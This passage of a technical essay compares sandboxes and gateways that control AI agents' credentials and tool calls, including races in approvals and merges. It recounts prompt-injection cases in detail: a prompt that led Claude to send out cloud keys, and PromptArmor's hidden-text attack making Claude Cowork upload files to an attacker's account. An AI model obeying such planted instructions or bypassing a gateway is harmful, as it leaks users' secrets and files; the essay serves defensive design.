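The Gofer can still serve its original purpose. Developers can write extensions that supply files from remote or encrypted storage, so a program can read them through ordinary file calls.

### The cost of reimplementing Linux

A confined program can't use Linux features that the Sentry doesn't implement. If the Sentry implements a feature slightly differently from Linux, programs can fail in ways that are hard to trace. Jana and colleagues raised the same concern about Ostia, which reproduces only a small part of Linux's behaviour.

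Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tested how much this matters for AI agents. It trains agents on programming tasks by running their code and checking whether the project's tests pass, so a failure caused by the sandbox would count against correct code. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 cases from ten collections in both gVisor and an ordinary container. The table below shows the pass rates for four of the collections and overall.

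| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The engineers found and fixed compatibility problems that affected about 1.7% of the cases, or nearly 1,300. The problems were concentrated in a few projects, so one fix often resolved hundreds of cases. AI agents did much of the diagnosis by comparing logs and source code, and engineers reviewed the agents' conclusions.

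One bug involved `poll`, which a program uses to wait for activity on several descriptors. The program lists the events to wait for, and Linux writes the results in a separate field. gVisor also changed the program's list, which caused tmux, a terminal program, to use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. The Sentry also lacked some features altogether, such as `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files.

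Some failures came from the programs themselves. A test of an Android email app often failed in gVisor because one part of the build deleted a directory while another part was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls made this race more likely but did not create it. The same test failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container.

After the fixes, gVisor's overall pass rate was 0.13 percentage points higher than the ordinary container's. Unrelated differences between runs could explain that lead, since they seem to have put gVisor 1.5 points ahead in SWE-Gym even before the fixes. The engineers also measured the improvement on the same cases they had used to find the bugs, so new software might fail at a rate closer to the one before the fixes, when gVisor was 1.6 points behind overall.

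gVisor can run a growing range of software. According to its blog, gVisor added support in September 2026 for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. This required several major additions to the Sentry.

### Running code for AI agents

The project now presents gVisor as *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. gVisor's list of users also includes OpenAI and Modal. OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks" such as running code, and Modal, a cloud company, runs its customers' computing jobs in gVisor. Google's GKE Agent Sandbox, a cloud service for running agents, also relies on gVisor. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, according to Google Cloud, use of the service rose more than sevenfold in less than four weeks after its general release in May 2026.

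gVisor can run an entire agent or only the code that the agent writes. gVisor's compatibility list includes Claude Code and OpenClaw, two programs that run agents. Anthropic uses the narrower arrangement in its chat service, claude.ai, where the code that its model Claude writes runs in a temporary gVisor container on the company's servers.

gVisor doesn't decide whether an agent's action is one the user wanted. If its configuration gives a program access to a folder and the network, the program can send the folder's contents elsewhere using calls that the Sentry handles correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that gVisor and the company's other established isolation tools had been dependable. The part that failed was a proxy the company had written itself to control where another product, Claude Cowork, could send data.

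## Three kinds of AI agent gateway

Companies use "gateway" for products that do very different jobs. Some gateways only decide whether an agent may make a call, some attach a password or key to a request the agent has written, and some carry out the whole operation.

Suppose Ana keeps her website's code on GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories, and asks an agent to report a bug in it. The agent should create an *issue*, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and tasks. Whichever program sends it, the request that reaches GitHub looks roughly like this:

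```http
POST /repos/ana/website/issues
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's token>

{"title": "The login button does nothing"}
```

The token is a *credential*, a secret that shows GitHub the sender may act for Ana. It is a *bearer* token, so anyone with a copy can use it. It also permits much more than this task requires. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, a token needs the `repo` permission to create an issue in a private repository, which also allows copying the code and proposing changes to it.

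Four questions help to tell whether a gateway filters or delegates:

1. Who holds the credential? Anyone who has the token can act without the gateway.
2. Who composes the request? If the agent does, the gateway has to judge whatever the agent writes.
3. Who resolves the names? `api.github.com` stands for a server and `ana/website` for a repository, and some program has to look up each of them.
4. Does the agent have another route? A gateway can't control a request that never reaches it.

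In Ostia, the broker had the access, made the call and looked up the file, and the kernel module blocked the other routes.

### Gateways that only decide

Suppose Ana runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, directly on her laptop:

1. The model issues a tool call to run `gh issue create`. `gh` is GitHub's own command-line program.
2. The harness compares the call with its permission rules, or passes it to a *hook*, a program that checks calls before they run.
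3. The rules or the hook return "allow" or "deny", or the harness asks Ana.
4. If the answer is "allow", the harness runs `gh`, which finds Ana's token on the laptop and sends the request.

This is filtering, because the agent's side has the token all along and makes the call itself. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that an agent's session can inherit a GitHub token from the user's command line. Programs the agent starts can then read the token, even if the agent never does. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported in May 2026 that credentials pass through the agent in most deployments of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

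A rule about `gh issue create` also misses a Python script that sends the same request. Claude Code asks before a command deletes an important directory, and Anthropic describes this check as "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

The decision can also come from a separate service. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system in which a language model plans tool calls and an execution layer runs them. Before each call, the execution layer applies three tests:

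```text
t ∈ S
I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)
C(t, p, u) = allow
```

The tool *t* must be on the list *S* of permitted tools. The impact *I* of calling it with the parameters *p* is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The impact must not exceed *σ*, a limit set by whoever started the task, or *c*, a limit for that tool. Creating an issue is a write, so its impact is 1. A person's request normally has a *σ* of 1, so Ana's agent can create the issue, but an agent started by a routine schedule has a *σ* of 0 and can't.

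*C* is the answer of an external authorisation service, which may apply any policy its owner likes. For Ana's request, the execution layer would send the service a message like this:

```json
{"tool": "create_issue", "params": {"repo": "ana/website"}, "user": "ana"}
```

The service replies with "allow" or "deny", and if it doesn't reply, the execution layer refuses the call. It is a monitor in the same sense as J2's. It doesn't need a GitHub token, and it depends on the execution layer to run the calls it approves.

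KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal. It tells the model only that a step failed, which makes it harder for a manipulated model to probe the policy by trying variations. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents for other companies, instead lets a person who denies a call attach a message, such as a suggestion to read a different file, according to a reference guide titled *Managed Agents*. The message helps an agent correct a mistake, but it can also reveal the policy to an attacker.

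### Gateways that attach the credential

With credential injection, the agent still composes the request, but it no longer has the token. Docker offers this in its sandboxes for coding agents:

1. Ana stores her GitHub token on the host, outside the sandbox.
2. The agent runs `gh issue create` inside the sandbox, where a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` stands in for the token.
3. `gh` composes the request, which goes to a proxy on the host.
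4. The proxy recognises a request to GitHub, writes the real token into the `Authorization` line and forwards the request.
5. GitHub creates the issue, and its reply goes back to `gh`.

Google's service for hosting agents works in much the same way. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) sets the token inside the sandbox to "dummy" because `gh` checks that a token exists before it sends anything.

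GitHub requires HTTPS, so `gh` encrypts its requests. To insert a token, the proxy has to decrypt the request, add the token and re-encrypt the request for GitHub, so the sandbox must be set up to trust the proxy's certificate.

This is partial delegation because the proxy holds the credential and makes the connection to GitHub, but the agent's program writes the rest of the request. If the proxy checks only the host name, the agent can use Ana's token for anything the token permits. A narrower rule must also check the method and path, here `POST` and `/repos/ana/website/issues`.

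Some products support such rules. In a tutorial for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for sandboxing agents, the policy for GitHub allows `GET` requests, which read data, and blocks `POST`, `PUT` and `DELETE`. Under that policy, Ana's agent could read issues but not create them. Anthropic has a similar proxy for Claude Tag, which works in Slack channels. An administrator can limit a credential to one host, to paths with a given prefix or to read-only methods. If a request matches such a rule, the proxy attaches the credential. If no rule matches but the host is on the allowed list, the proxy sends the request without a credential. It blocks all other requests.

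Several cloud providers also inject credentials for agents on Anthropic's service. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that Vercel does this in the firewall around its sandboxes. Cloudflare uses outbound proxies that customers can program, including with separate rules for each agent, according to WWT's *Announcing Claude Managed Agents on Cloudflare*.

OpenShell uses injection for the language model's API key. According to NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026), code in the sandbox sends its model requests to `inference.local`. A router removes any credential the code supplied, adds the real key and forwards the request to the model. This protects only the model's key, so a GitHub token in the same sandbox would need separate protection.

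The term "injection" does not reliably mean that a credential stays outside the sandbox. LangChain has a setting named `inject_credentials` that puts the GitHub token into the sandbox as an environment variable, where the agent's programs can read it. E2B, another sandbox provider, uses the name `dangerouslyAuthenticate` for a function that stores Git credentials inside the sandbox.

### CB4A separates the decision from the credential

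A proxy that injects credentials usually also decides which requests get them. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes separating these two jobs. CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It is not a standard, and this version expired on 30 September 2026.

Under CB4A, Ana's agent first sends a signed request that gives its identity, the service, the action, the repository and how long it needs access. A *policy decision point* checks these details against its rules and the agent's past behaviour. It can approve the request, refuse it or refer it to a person. The agent also states a reason, but the decision point must ignore it, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one.

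The decision point, which never handles keys, sends its approvals to a *credential delivery point*, which has access to the stored keys but makes no policy decisions. In Ostia's terms, CB4A divides the broker into a monitor and a part that has the access.

An attacker who takes over the decision point therefore can't read the stored keys. However, the attacker can still sign approvals, and the delivery point would use the keys to act on them.

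The draft describes three ways to give an agent access:

- In Model A, a proxy adds the real credential to each request, as Docker's does.
- In Model B, the delivery point obtains a short-lived token with narrow permissions and gives it to the agent, which then contacts the service directly. GitHub can issue such tokens for particular repositories.
- In Model C, the agent receives the long-lived credential, and the broker arranges to revoke it afterwards. Hartman advises against this for new systems.

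Hartman recommends Model B, which resembles the way Ostia's broker passes a file descriptor. The agent gets limited access and then uses it without asking again. But a descriptor's number is useless outside the process that holds it, while a copied bearer token works from any computer until it expires. CB4A therefore ties the token to the agent's private key. The agent signs each request with this key, and the service checks the signature.

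In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that most companies should adopt Model A first. Tying a token to a key works only if the service checks the signature, and there is no such check for GitHub's personal access tokens or most other tokens for online services. Posta writes for agentgateway, which implements Model A, so the argument favours his own product. His objection to key-bound tokens still holds for any service that doesn't check signatures.

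The draft also lists drawbacks of Model A: the extra network hop, the risk that one failed proxy stops every agent, and the need for the proxy to understand each service's requests.

### How agentgateway obtains a GitHub token

A company's login system can't issue GitHub tokens, so Ana has to give her consent on GitHub's own site. The commercial version of agentgateway handles this as follows:

1. Ana's agent connects to the gateway, and she logs in with her company account. The agent receives a token that identifies her to the gateway.
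2. The agent calls a GitHub tool. The gateway has no GitHub token for Ana, so it returns an error with a link.
3. Ana opens the link and gives her consent. GitHub issues a token, and the gateway stores it under her identity.
4. The agent repeats the call. The gateway adds the stored token and forwards the call to an MCP server.
5. The MCP server sends the request to GitHub, and the result returns through the gateway.

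The agent never receives the GitHub token, but the MCP server does, because it needs the token for step 5.

Posta presents this as Model A, and the gateway itself only attaches a credential. But in this example the agent just names a tool and its arguments, and the MCP server composes the request to GitHub, so the whole arrangement is close to execution. When agentgateway carries requests that the agent has written for an online service, it does plain credential injection.

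### Gateways that carry out the operation

In the third design, the agent names an operation and its arguments, and software outside the sandbox builds and sends the request. Managed Agents, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses this design for MCP tools. A developer first stores Ana's GitHub token in a *vault*, a store for credentials, and links the token to the address of GitHub's MCP server. Creating the issue then takes five steps:

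1. The model issues a tool call such as `create_issue`, with the repository and the title as arguments.
2. The call goes to Anthropic's proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy fetches the GitHub token linked to that server's address.
4. The proxy calls the server with the token, and the server creates the issue.
5. The proxy returns the result, and the model reads it.

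According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, even the harness never receives the credential. In an earlier design, credentials were kept alongside the model's code, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to steal them. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token.

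The proxy here works much like agentgateway, which also adds a token to an MCP call. The proxy and GitHub's server execute the call together. The agent can't write an arbitrary request to GitHub by this route, because it can only choose among the tools that the server offers.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that nobody can change the server address of a stored credential, so an agent can't redirect the token to another server. A developer who wants a different server has to create a new credential. Anyone with a key for the same workspace can still attach Ana's vault to their own session, although they can't read the token. OpenAI's service for agents also links each stored credential to one MCP server.

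*Custom tools* in Managed Agents come closer to Ostia. When the agent calls one, the session pauses while the customer's own application performs the operation and returns the result. Because the application writes the request to GitHub, its programmers can restrict that request as much as they like. For example, they could offer a tool named `report_website_bug` that accepts only a title and a description, so the agent couldn't choose the repository.

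### Where Managed Agents keeps the Git token

Git, the program that manages the code itself, works differently. If a developer attaches a GitHub repository to a session, the service copies it into the sandbox, where the agent runs ordinary `git` commands. Sending changes back to GitHub requires a token, which the agent's programs might be able to read.

Anthropic's descriptions don't make clear where the service keeps the token. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the service uses the token to copy the repository and then wires it "into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to send changes. Taken literally, this could put the token in a file inside the sandbox, although Anthropic adds that the agent never handles it. *Accessing GitHub*, the documentation page, covers what the token is for but not where it is stored.

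The guide *Managed Agents* says that the token never enters the container, and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request has left the sandbox. The guide appears to be Anthropic's own text, but the copy is on a third-party site. Anthropic confirms this arrangement for a related product, Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that Git in those sessions has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the content of the request, including which branch the agent is changing, before it attaches the real token.

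So the token in Managed Agents is probably outside the sandbox too. If so, the Git arrangement is a form of credential injection, since Git composes the request inside the sandbox and the proxy adds the token.

According to the guide, the Git proxy also adds the token to requests to GitHub's API. If so, an agent could create Ana's issue by sending a request from its sandbox, even if the developer had required a person's approval for the `create_issue` tool. But the guide is inconsistent, because it also says an attached repository gives access only to files and Git.

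Managed Agents has since added another form of injection. In Anthropic's *Credentials*, an environment variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder, and the service replaces it with the secret in outgoing requests. The developer can list up to 16 hosts that may receive the secret, or allow every host the sandbox can reach.

### Closing the other routes

Keeping the token out of the sandbox prevents the agent from using Ana's access directly, but only if the agent can't reach another copy. Hartman recommends keeping the agent away from the vault and blocking its direct connections to any service behind the broker, since a hijacked agent will try them. He also suggests searching the service's logs for calls that the broker did not make.

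Proxy settings alone don't close these routes, because some programs ignore the settings. The `fetch` function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, does so by default. Such requests bypass the gateway unless the network blocks direct connections, in which case they fail, as a call on Ostia's list did when the library missed it.

In Managed Agents, a developer can give a hosted sandbox almost unrestricted internet access or limit it to a list of hosts. Anthropic says customers who run the sandboxes on their own computers must set up the restrictions themselves. Data can also leak through an allowed host. In the Claude Cowork incident, a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on an approved service (InfoQ, 2026).

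The table applies the four questions to these arrangements. The third question covers only the server's name, because GitHub itself usually looks up `ana/website`.

| Arrangement | Who holds the GitHub credential? | Who composes the request to GitHub? | Who looks up GitHub's server? | Does the agent have another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule or hook | The agent's side | The agent's program | The agent's program | Yes, any program that can read the token |
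| CB4A, Model B | The agent, for a short time | The agent's program | The agent's program | Yes, until the token expires |
| Docker's proxy | The proxy's side | The agent's program | The proxy | Only with another credential and a way past the proxy |
| agentgateway with an MCP server | The gateway, and the server during a call | The MCP server | The MCP server | Depends on the network and other credentials |
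| Managed Agents, Git | Probably Anthropic's side | Git in the sandbox | The Git proxy | Depends on the network and other credentials |
| Managed Agents, MCP tool | The vault, and GitHub's server during a call | GitHub's MCP server | The proxy, from the stored address | Possibly, through the Git proxy or an injected secret |
| Managed Agents, custom tool | The customer's application | The customer's application | The customer's application | Depends on what else the developer has attached |

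KAIJU's authorisation service belongs with the permission rules, because it also leaves the call to the software that asked.

You can't tell which row a product belongs in from its name or list of tools. For example, Anthropic offers two GitHub connectors for one version of its desktop app. Both provide the same family of tools, but they differ in where the MCP server runs and how the user logs in. With the server that GitHub hosts, Ana's computer sends the token with each call, whereas in Managed Agents, Anthropic's proxy sends it to the same server.

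## Which protections of delegation a gateway keeps

Ostia's broker ran on the same machine as the program it served, and a single kernel kept the program from bypassing the broker, opened the files and reported the results. A gateway for AI agents works across a network. The sandbox's operator has to keep the agent from bypassing the gateway, and a remote service such as GitHub carries out the operation. A gateway that executes calls can offer most of the protections Ostia's broker offered, but only if the sandbox and the remote service do what the kernel did for Ostia.

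### Removing the agent's own access

Programs confined by Ostia never run with privilege, which Garfinkel and colleagues count as a security advantage. An agent lacks privilege in the same way only if its sandbox contains no usable credential and can reach only the gateway over the network.

An agent that can read credentials can be made to leak them, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, a file of keys for Amazon's cloud services, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

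All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic reports that single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. The exercise was harder to defend against because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions the user did not ask for. The company concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

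If a gateway had held the cloud keys, the file would have contained nothing worth stealing. But installing a gateway doesn't delete the file or remove the agent's other tools. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected an external gateway to two agent programs and left their built-in shell, file and web tools on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never called the gateway.

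Kodathala lists three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
2. The agent runs on a private network whose only exit is the gateway, with none of the host's files available.
3. The gateway stores all secrets. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway fills them in after it has authorised a call.

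The third remedy ranks highest because it leaves a tool that bypasses the gateway with no credentials to use. It still depends on the second, because if the network is open, a hijacked agent without credentials can't act as Ana on GitHub but can send any document it has read to an attacker. The second remedy also depends on the third. Even if the gateway is the only exit, an agent with Ana's token in its sandbox can copy the token into something the gateway allows, such as the text of a public issue.

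### Controlling the request and the identity behind it

An attacker can also supply a credential, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A proxy let that machine reach only a short list of hosts, including `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs in order to work. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes these steps:

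1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a Word document that appears to contain instructions for analysing such files. It also contains hidden text in white, one-point type.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, and Claude reads the document.
4. The hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage, using an API key that the text supplies.
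5. The proxy sees that the request is going to `api.anthropic.com` and lets it through. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account.

Cowork never asked the user to approve anything during the attack. PromptArmor first showed the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and then used a different document to make the more resistant Opus 4.5 leak customer records. The weakness predated Cowork, and the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported it in Anthropic's chat service.

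Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine could not have prevented this, because the request used the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination hostname, which all of Anthropic's customers share, and not the key, which determines whose account receives the file. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that host.

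Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to its API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use a key planted by an attacker. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. But hostile code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

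This fix is still a filter, because a program in the sandbox writes the request and the proxy approves it. A proxy that injects credentials can get the same result by deleting any credential in the request and inserting the right one, as OpenShell does for requests to the language model. The upload would then go to the user's own account, whatever key the hidden text supplied. An Ostia broker had similar control, because it chose which identity to use when opening each file.

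Fixing the identity doesn't control what the agent does under it. Ana's token may allow writes to a public repository, so a hijacked agent could publish a private file there in her name. A custom tool that fixes the repository, like `report_website_bug`, can prevent this leak if the repository is private. The agent still supplies the text of each issue, just as a program in Ostia chose what it wrote to a file.

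### Checking a pull request before merging it

Delegation protected Ostia from many races because the broker worked from its own copy of each request. A gateway has the same protection because a tool call arrives as a message, and the agent can't change the repository's name in the gateway's copy after the check. Races can still occur over state that the broker or gateway doesn't control. For Ostia that was the file system, and for a gateway it is mostly the data held by the remote service.

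Suppose Ben wants to change Ana's website. He saves his changes as *commits*, or recorded versions, on a separate branch of the code. He then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. Each commit has a *hash*, an identifier computed from its contents and history. The gateway offers a tool that merges a pull request if Ana has approved it and its tests have passed.

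1. The agent asks the gateway to merge pull request 53.
2. The gateway asks GitHub for the latest commit in the pull request. Its hash begins with `6dcb09b`.
3. The gateway confirms that Ana approved this commit and that it passed the tests.
4. Ben adds another commit, which contains a malicious script.
5. The gateway tells GitHub to merge pull request 53, and GitHub merges the branch with the new commit included.

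The number 53 has the same weakness as a file name, because what it refers to can change. To prevent the race, the gateway names the reviewed commit when it asks for the merge:

```http
PUT /repos/ana/website/pulls/53/merge
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's token>

{"sha": "6dcb09b5b57875f334f61aebed695e2e4193db5e"}
```

According to GitHub's documentation, the service refuses the merge and returns a "409 Conflict" error unless the latest commit matches this hash. The comparison is now part of the merge, so Ben's late commit makes the call fail. Ostia's step-by-step `open` worked on the same principle, because the broker already held each directory it searched.

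Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer*, a bot that reviews and merges pull requests for the Bazel build tool, had this flaw. Before merging, it fetched the latest commit hash a second time and stopped if the hash had changed, but it then sent the merge request without a hash. A commit that arrived between that check and the merge would have been merged unreviewed. The programmers fixed this by adding the hash of the analysed commit to the merge request. Their description mentions no attack.

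The gateway has to send the hash it checked. If it instead fetched the latest hash from GitHub just before merging, the hashes would match even if nobody had reviewed the commit. On GitLab, when a merge fails because the hashes differ, the error message includes the current hash, according to McGivern, who wrote the feature. A program that automatically retried with that hash would merge the unreviewed commit.

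The hash also covers only Ben's branch. Ana's main branch may have changed since the tests ran, so the merged code can differ from the code that was tested.

### Approvals that go out of date

When a person has to approve a call, the gap between check and use can last for hours. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, addresses this by recording each approval as a receipt for one version of the code. A receipt *r* is valid in the current state *G* only under these conditions:

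```text
valid(r, G)  ⇔  trusted(r.actor)
             ∧  r.target = target(G)
             ∧  r.version = H(G)
             ∧  allowed(r.action, r.scope)
             ∧  ¬ r.consumed
             ∧  fresh(r, G)
```

The approval must come from a trusted person, apply to this pull request, cover the requested action, and be unused and unexpired. The third line requires the approved version to equal *H(G)*, the hash of the latest commit. If Ben adds a commit, *H(G)* changes and Ana's approval becomes invalid, even if the pull request looks the same on her screen. The gateway should still send the hash with the merge, because *H(G)* can change just after the gateway evaluates the formula.

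*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates what can happen when software doesn't check a file's version before making an approved change. One agent session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session then got approval for its own change and saved a newer version of the file. When the first session's approval came through, the software rechecked the user, the path, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, but not the version of the file, so it overwrote the newer contents. The experiment completed this sequence once, which proves that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

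### When the remote service offers no such check

GitLab's merge interface once had no hash parameter. A customer asked for one in GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API*, pointing out that GitHub's made automated merging much safer. Without it, a gateway could check a merge request repeatedly and still merge something other than what it had checked.

A gateway in this position can only shorten the gap between checking a request and acting on it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a broker that, just before acting, compares the system's live state with its state at approval. This catches changes made while the approved request was waiting. If the state changes after the comparison, the outdated request can still go through unless the service itself rejects it.

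In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that read something with one tool call and act on it with another. They judged 56 of the 66 tasks in their benchmark to be open to a race. Part of the gap between the two calls is the time the model takes to choose the second. Combining two calls into one tool cut the average gap in a set of messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tool atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between its two steps, but a remote service can still change its data within 0.07 seconds. Watson's attacks on system call wrappers succeeded every time with gaps of a few millionths of a second. But those attacks ran on the same machine as their target, and an attacker who reaches GitHub over the internet has less control over timing. Shortening the gap may help a gateway more than it helped the wrappers, but it doesn't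 remove the race condition.

According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the service that owns the data should check the authorisation in the same indivisible step as the write. If a different service owns the approval, the paper proposes a reservation that the write uses up.

A gateway can prevent races on its own records without outside help. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each request an operation that costs one credit. If the gateway checks both requests before recording either, both pass and the team spends 11. The gateway can avoid this by reserving the credit as part of the check.

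Gateways that handle local files also have to deal with symbolic links. Anthropic warns that software must resolve links before it checks a path, but J2 did so and was still vulnerable to links created after the check.

Researchers have only recently begun to study these races in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, found only two papers on them. One was *Mind the Gap*. The other found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where it occurs because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

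### Knowing whether the call succeeded

J2's monitor decided whether to allow a call before it ran, so the decision could not depend on whether the call succeeded, whereas an Ostia broker received the call's result. This difference matters for any rule that counts operations, such as "send this report once".

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, had to decide what such a rule should count. Agenra is a policy language for agents. Its core, written in the proof language Lean, decides on each call, and separate Python code runs the tool. In their main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once:

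1. The agent proposes to send the report. The core checks the report's contents, the address and the remaining quota.
2. If every check passes, the core raises the number of sends used from 0 to 1.
3. The Python code calls the mail tool.
4. The tool reports a failure. The number stays at 1, and the core refuses a second attempt.

Agenra counts the attempt against the quota because the outcome may be unknown. For example, a mail server might accept the message just before the connection breaks, and the tool would return an error even though Alice had received the report. If the core then restored the quota, the agent could send the report again.

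This rule also blocks a legitimate retry after a harmless failure. The developer could raise the quota to two, but Shivakumar and colleagues found that the agent could then send a second report even when the first had arrived. Agenra's proofs assume that calls happen one at a time, so they don't cover simultaneous requests like those from the team with 9 credits.

A gateway that executes calls receives the service's reply directly. When it asks GitHub to merge a pull request, the reply shows whether the merge succeeded, was rejected because the hash was out of date, or could not be performed. The gateway can then count only the merges that took place and record why the others failed. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that an approved action can have no effect because a credential or an external service fails.

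If the reply gets lost, the executing gateway has no more information about the outcome than Agenra does. Ostia rarely had this problem because the kernel and the broker were on the same machine. A gateway can sometimes check afterwards. For example, GitHub offers a request that returns 204 if a pull request has been merged and 404 if it has not. To check whether it had created a new issue, the gateway would have to search the repository. Until the outcome is confirmed, it is safer to count the attempt, as Agenra does.

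A successful reply also doesn't mean that the user wanted the action. Anthropic notes that when a malicious tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

### Returning data or access

An Ostia broker returned a descriptor that the viewer could use without making another request. A gateway that executes calls usually returns data, such as the text of an issue, and the agent has to make a new call for anything further. This takes longer, but the gateway can check, record or refuse every operation.

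The gateway can also inspect tool results before the model reads them. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's proxies can pass tool results to a classifier, which may be a small, fast model. Anthropic accepts the added delay even though the classifier will miss some attacks.

A short-lived token with limited permissions, as in CB4A's Model B, is closer to a descriptor. Cowork's virtual machine receives such a token for each session, while the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's login. The table compares the three kinds of result.

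| | Descriptor from Ostia | Short-lived, limited token | Data from an executing gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives access to | One open file or connection | Whatever limits the service supports | Nothing beyond the data itself |
| Who controls later operations | The kernel, within the rights of the descriptor | The remote service | The gateway, on each new call |
| Can an attacker use a copy elsewhere? | No, the number works only in that process | Yes, unless the service ties it to a key | Yes, the attacker can read the data |
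| When the access ends | When the program closes it or exits | When it expires or someone revokes it | When the call ends |

The first row is the main problem for tokens. A descriptor covers exactly one file because the kernel can grant access to individual files, but a token can be only as narrow as the service allows. According to GitHub's documentation, merging a pull request requires a token with write permission for the repository's contents. That permission isn't limited to pull request 53 and also allows changes to the repository's files. If Ana's agent were hijacked while it held such a token, it could skip the reviewed pull request and change the code directly. A five-minute lifetime would limit how long it could do this, but a change takes only a few seconds.

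A token can be narrower if the gateway's own software checks it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes tokens that each permit one high-risk tool call, whereas a program can use a descriptor repeatedly. Software outside the model verifies the token before running the tool. In a single-process test, this software rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token. A gateway spread over several servers would also need a shared record of used tokens.

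A token can also outlast the reason for issuing it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore ties an authorisation to the action, its target and parameters, a time limit and the version of the facts the decision was based on. If someone withdraws an approval or the target changes, the version no longer matches and the agent must request a new decision. A descriptor needs fewer of these conditions because it doesn't depend on the file's name. But the kernel doesn't check with the broker again if the policy changes, so a program can keep using a file it would no longer be allowed to open.

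### How much delay a gateway adds

A gateway adds far more time to each call than an Ostia broker did, but it usually lengthens the call by a much smaller percentage. *Cartograph* (2026) compared calls to a simple tool with and without a gateway, and the gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%. That is roughly 180 times the 27 microseconds that Ostia added to an `open` call.

The 5 milliseconds the gateway added were a small share of each call's time partly because every call in the test, with or without the gateway, started a new server. Starting the program took about 400 milliseconds, and setting up the connection took another 250. If the server were already running and the tool took 50 milliseconds, the gateway would add 10%. The test also had only ten trials.

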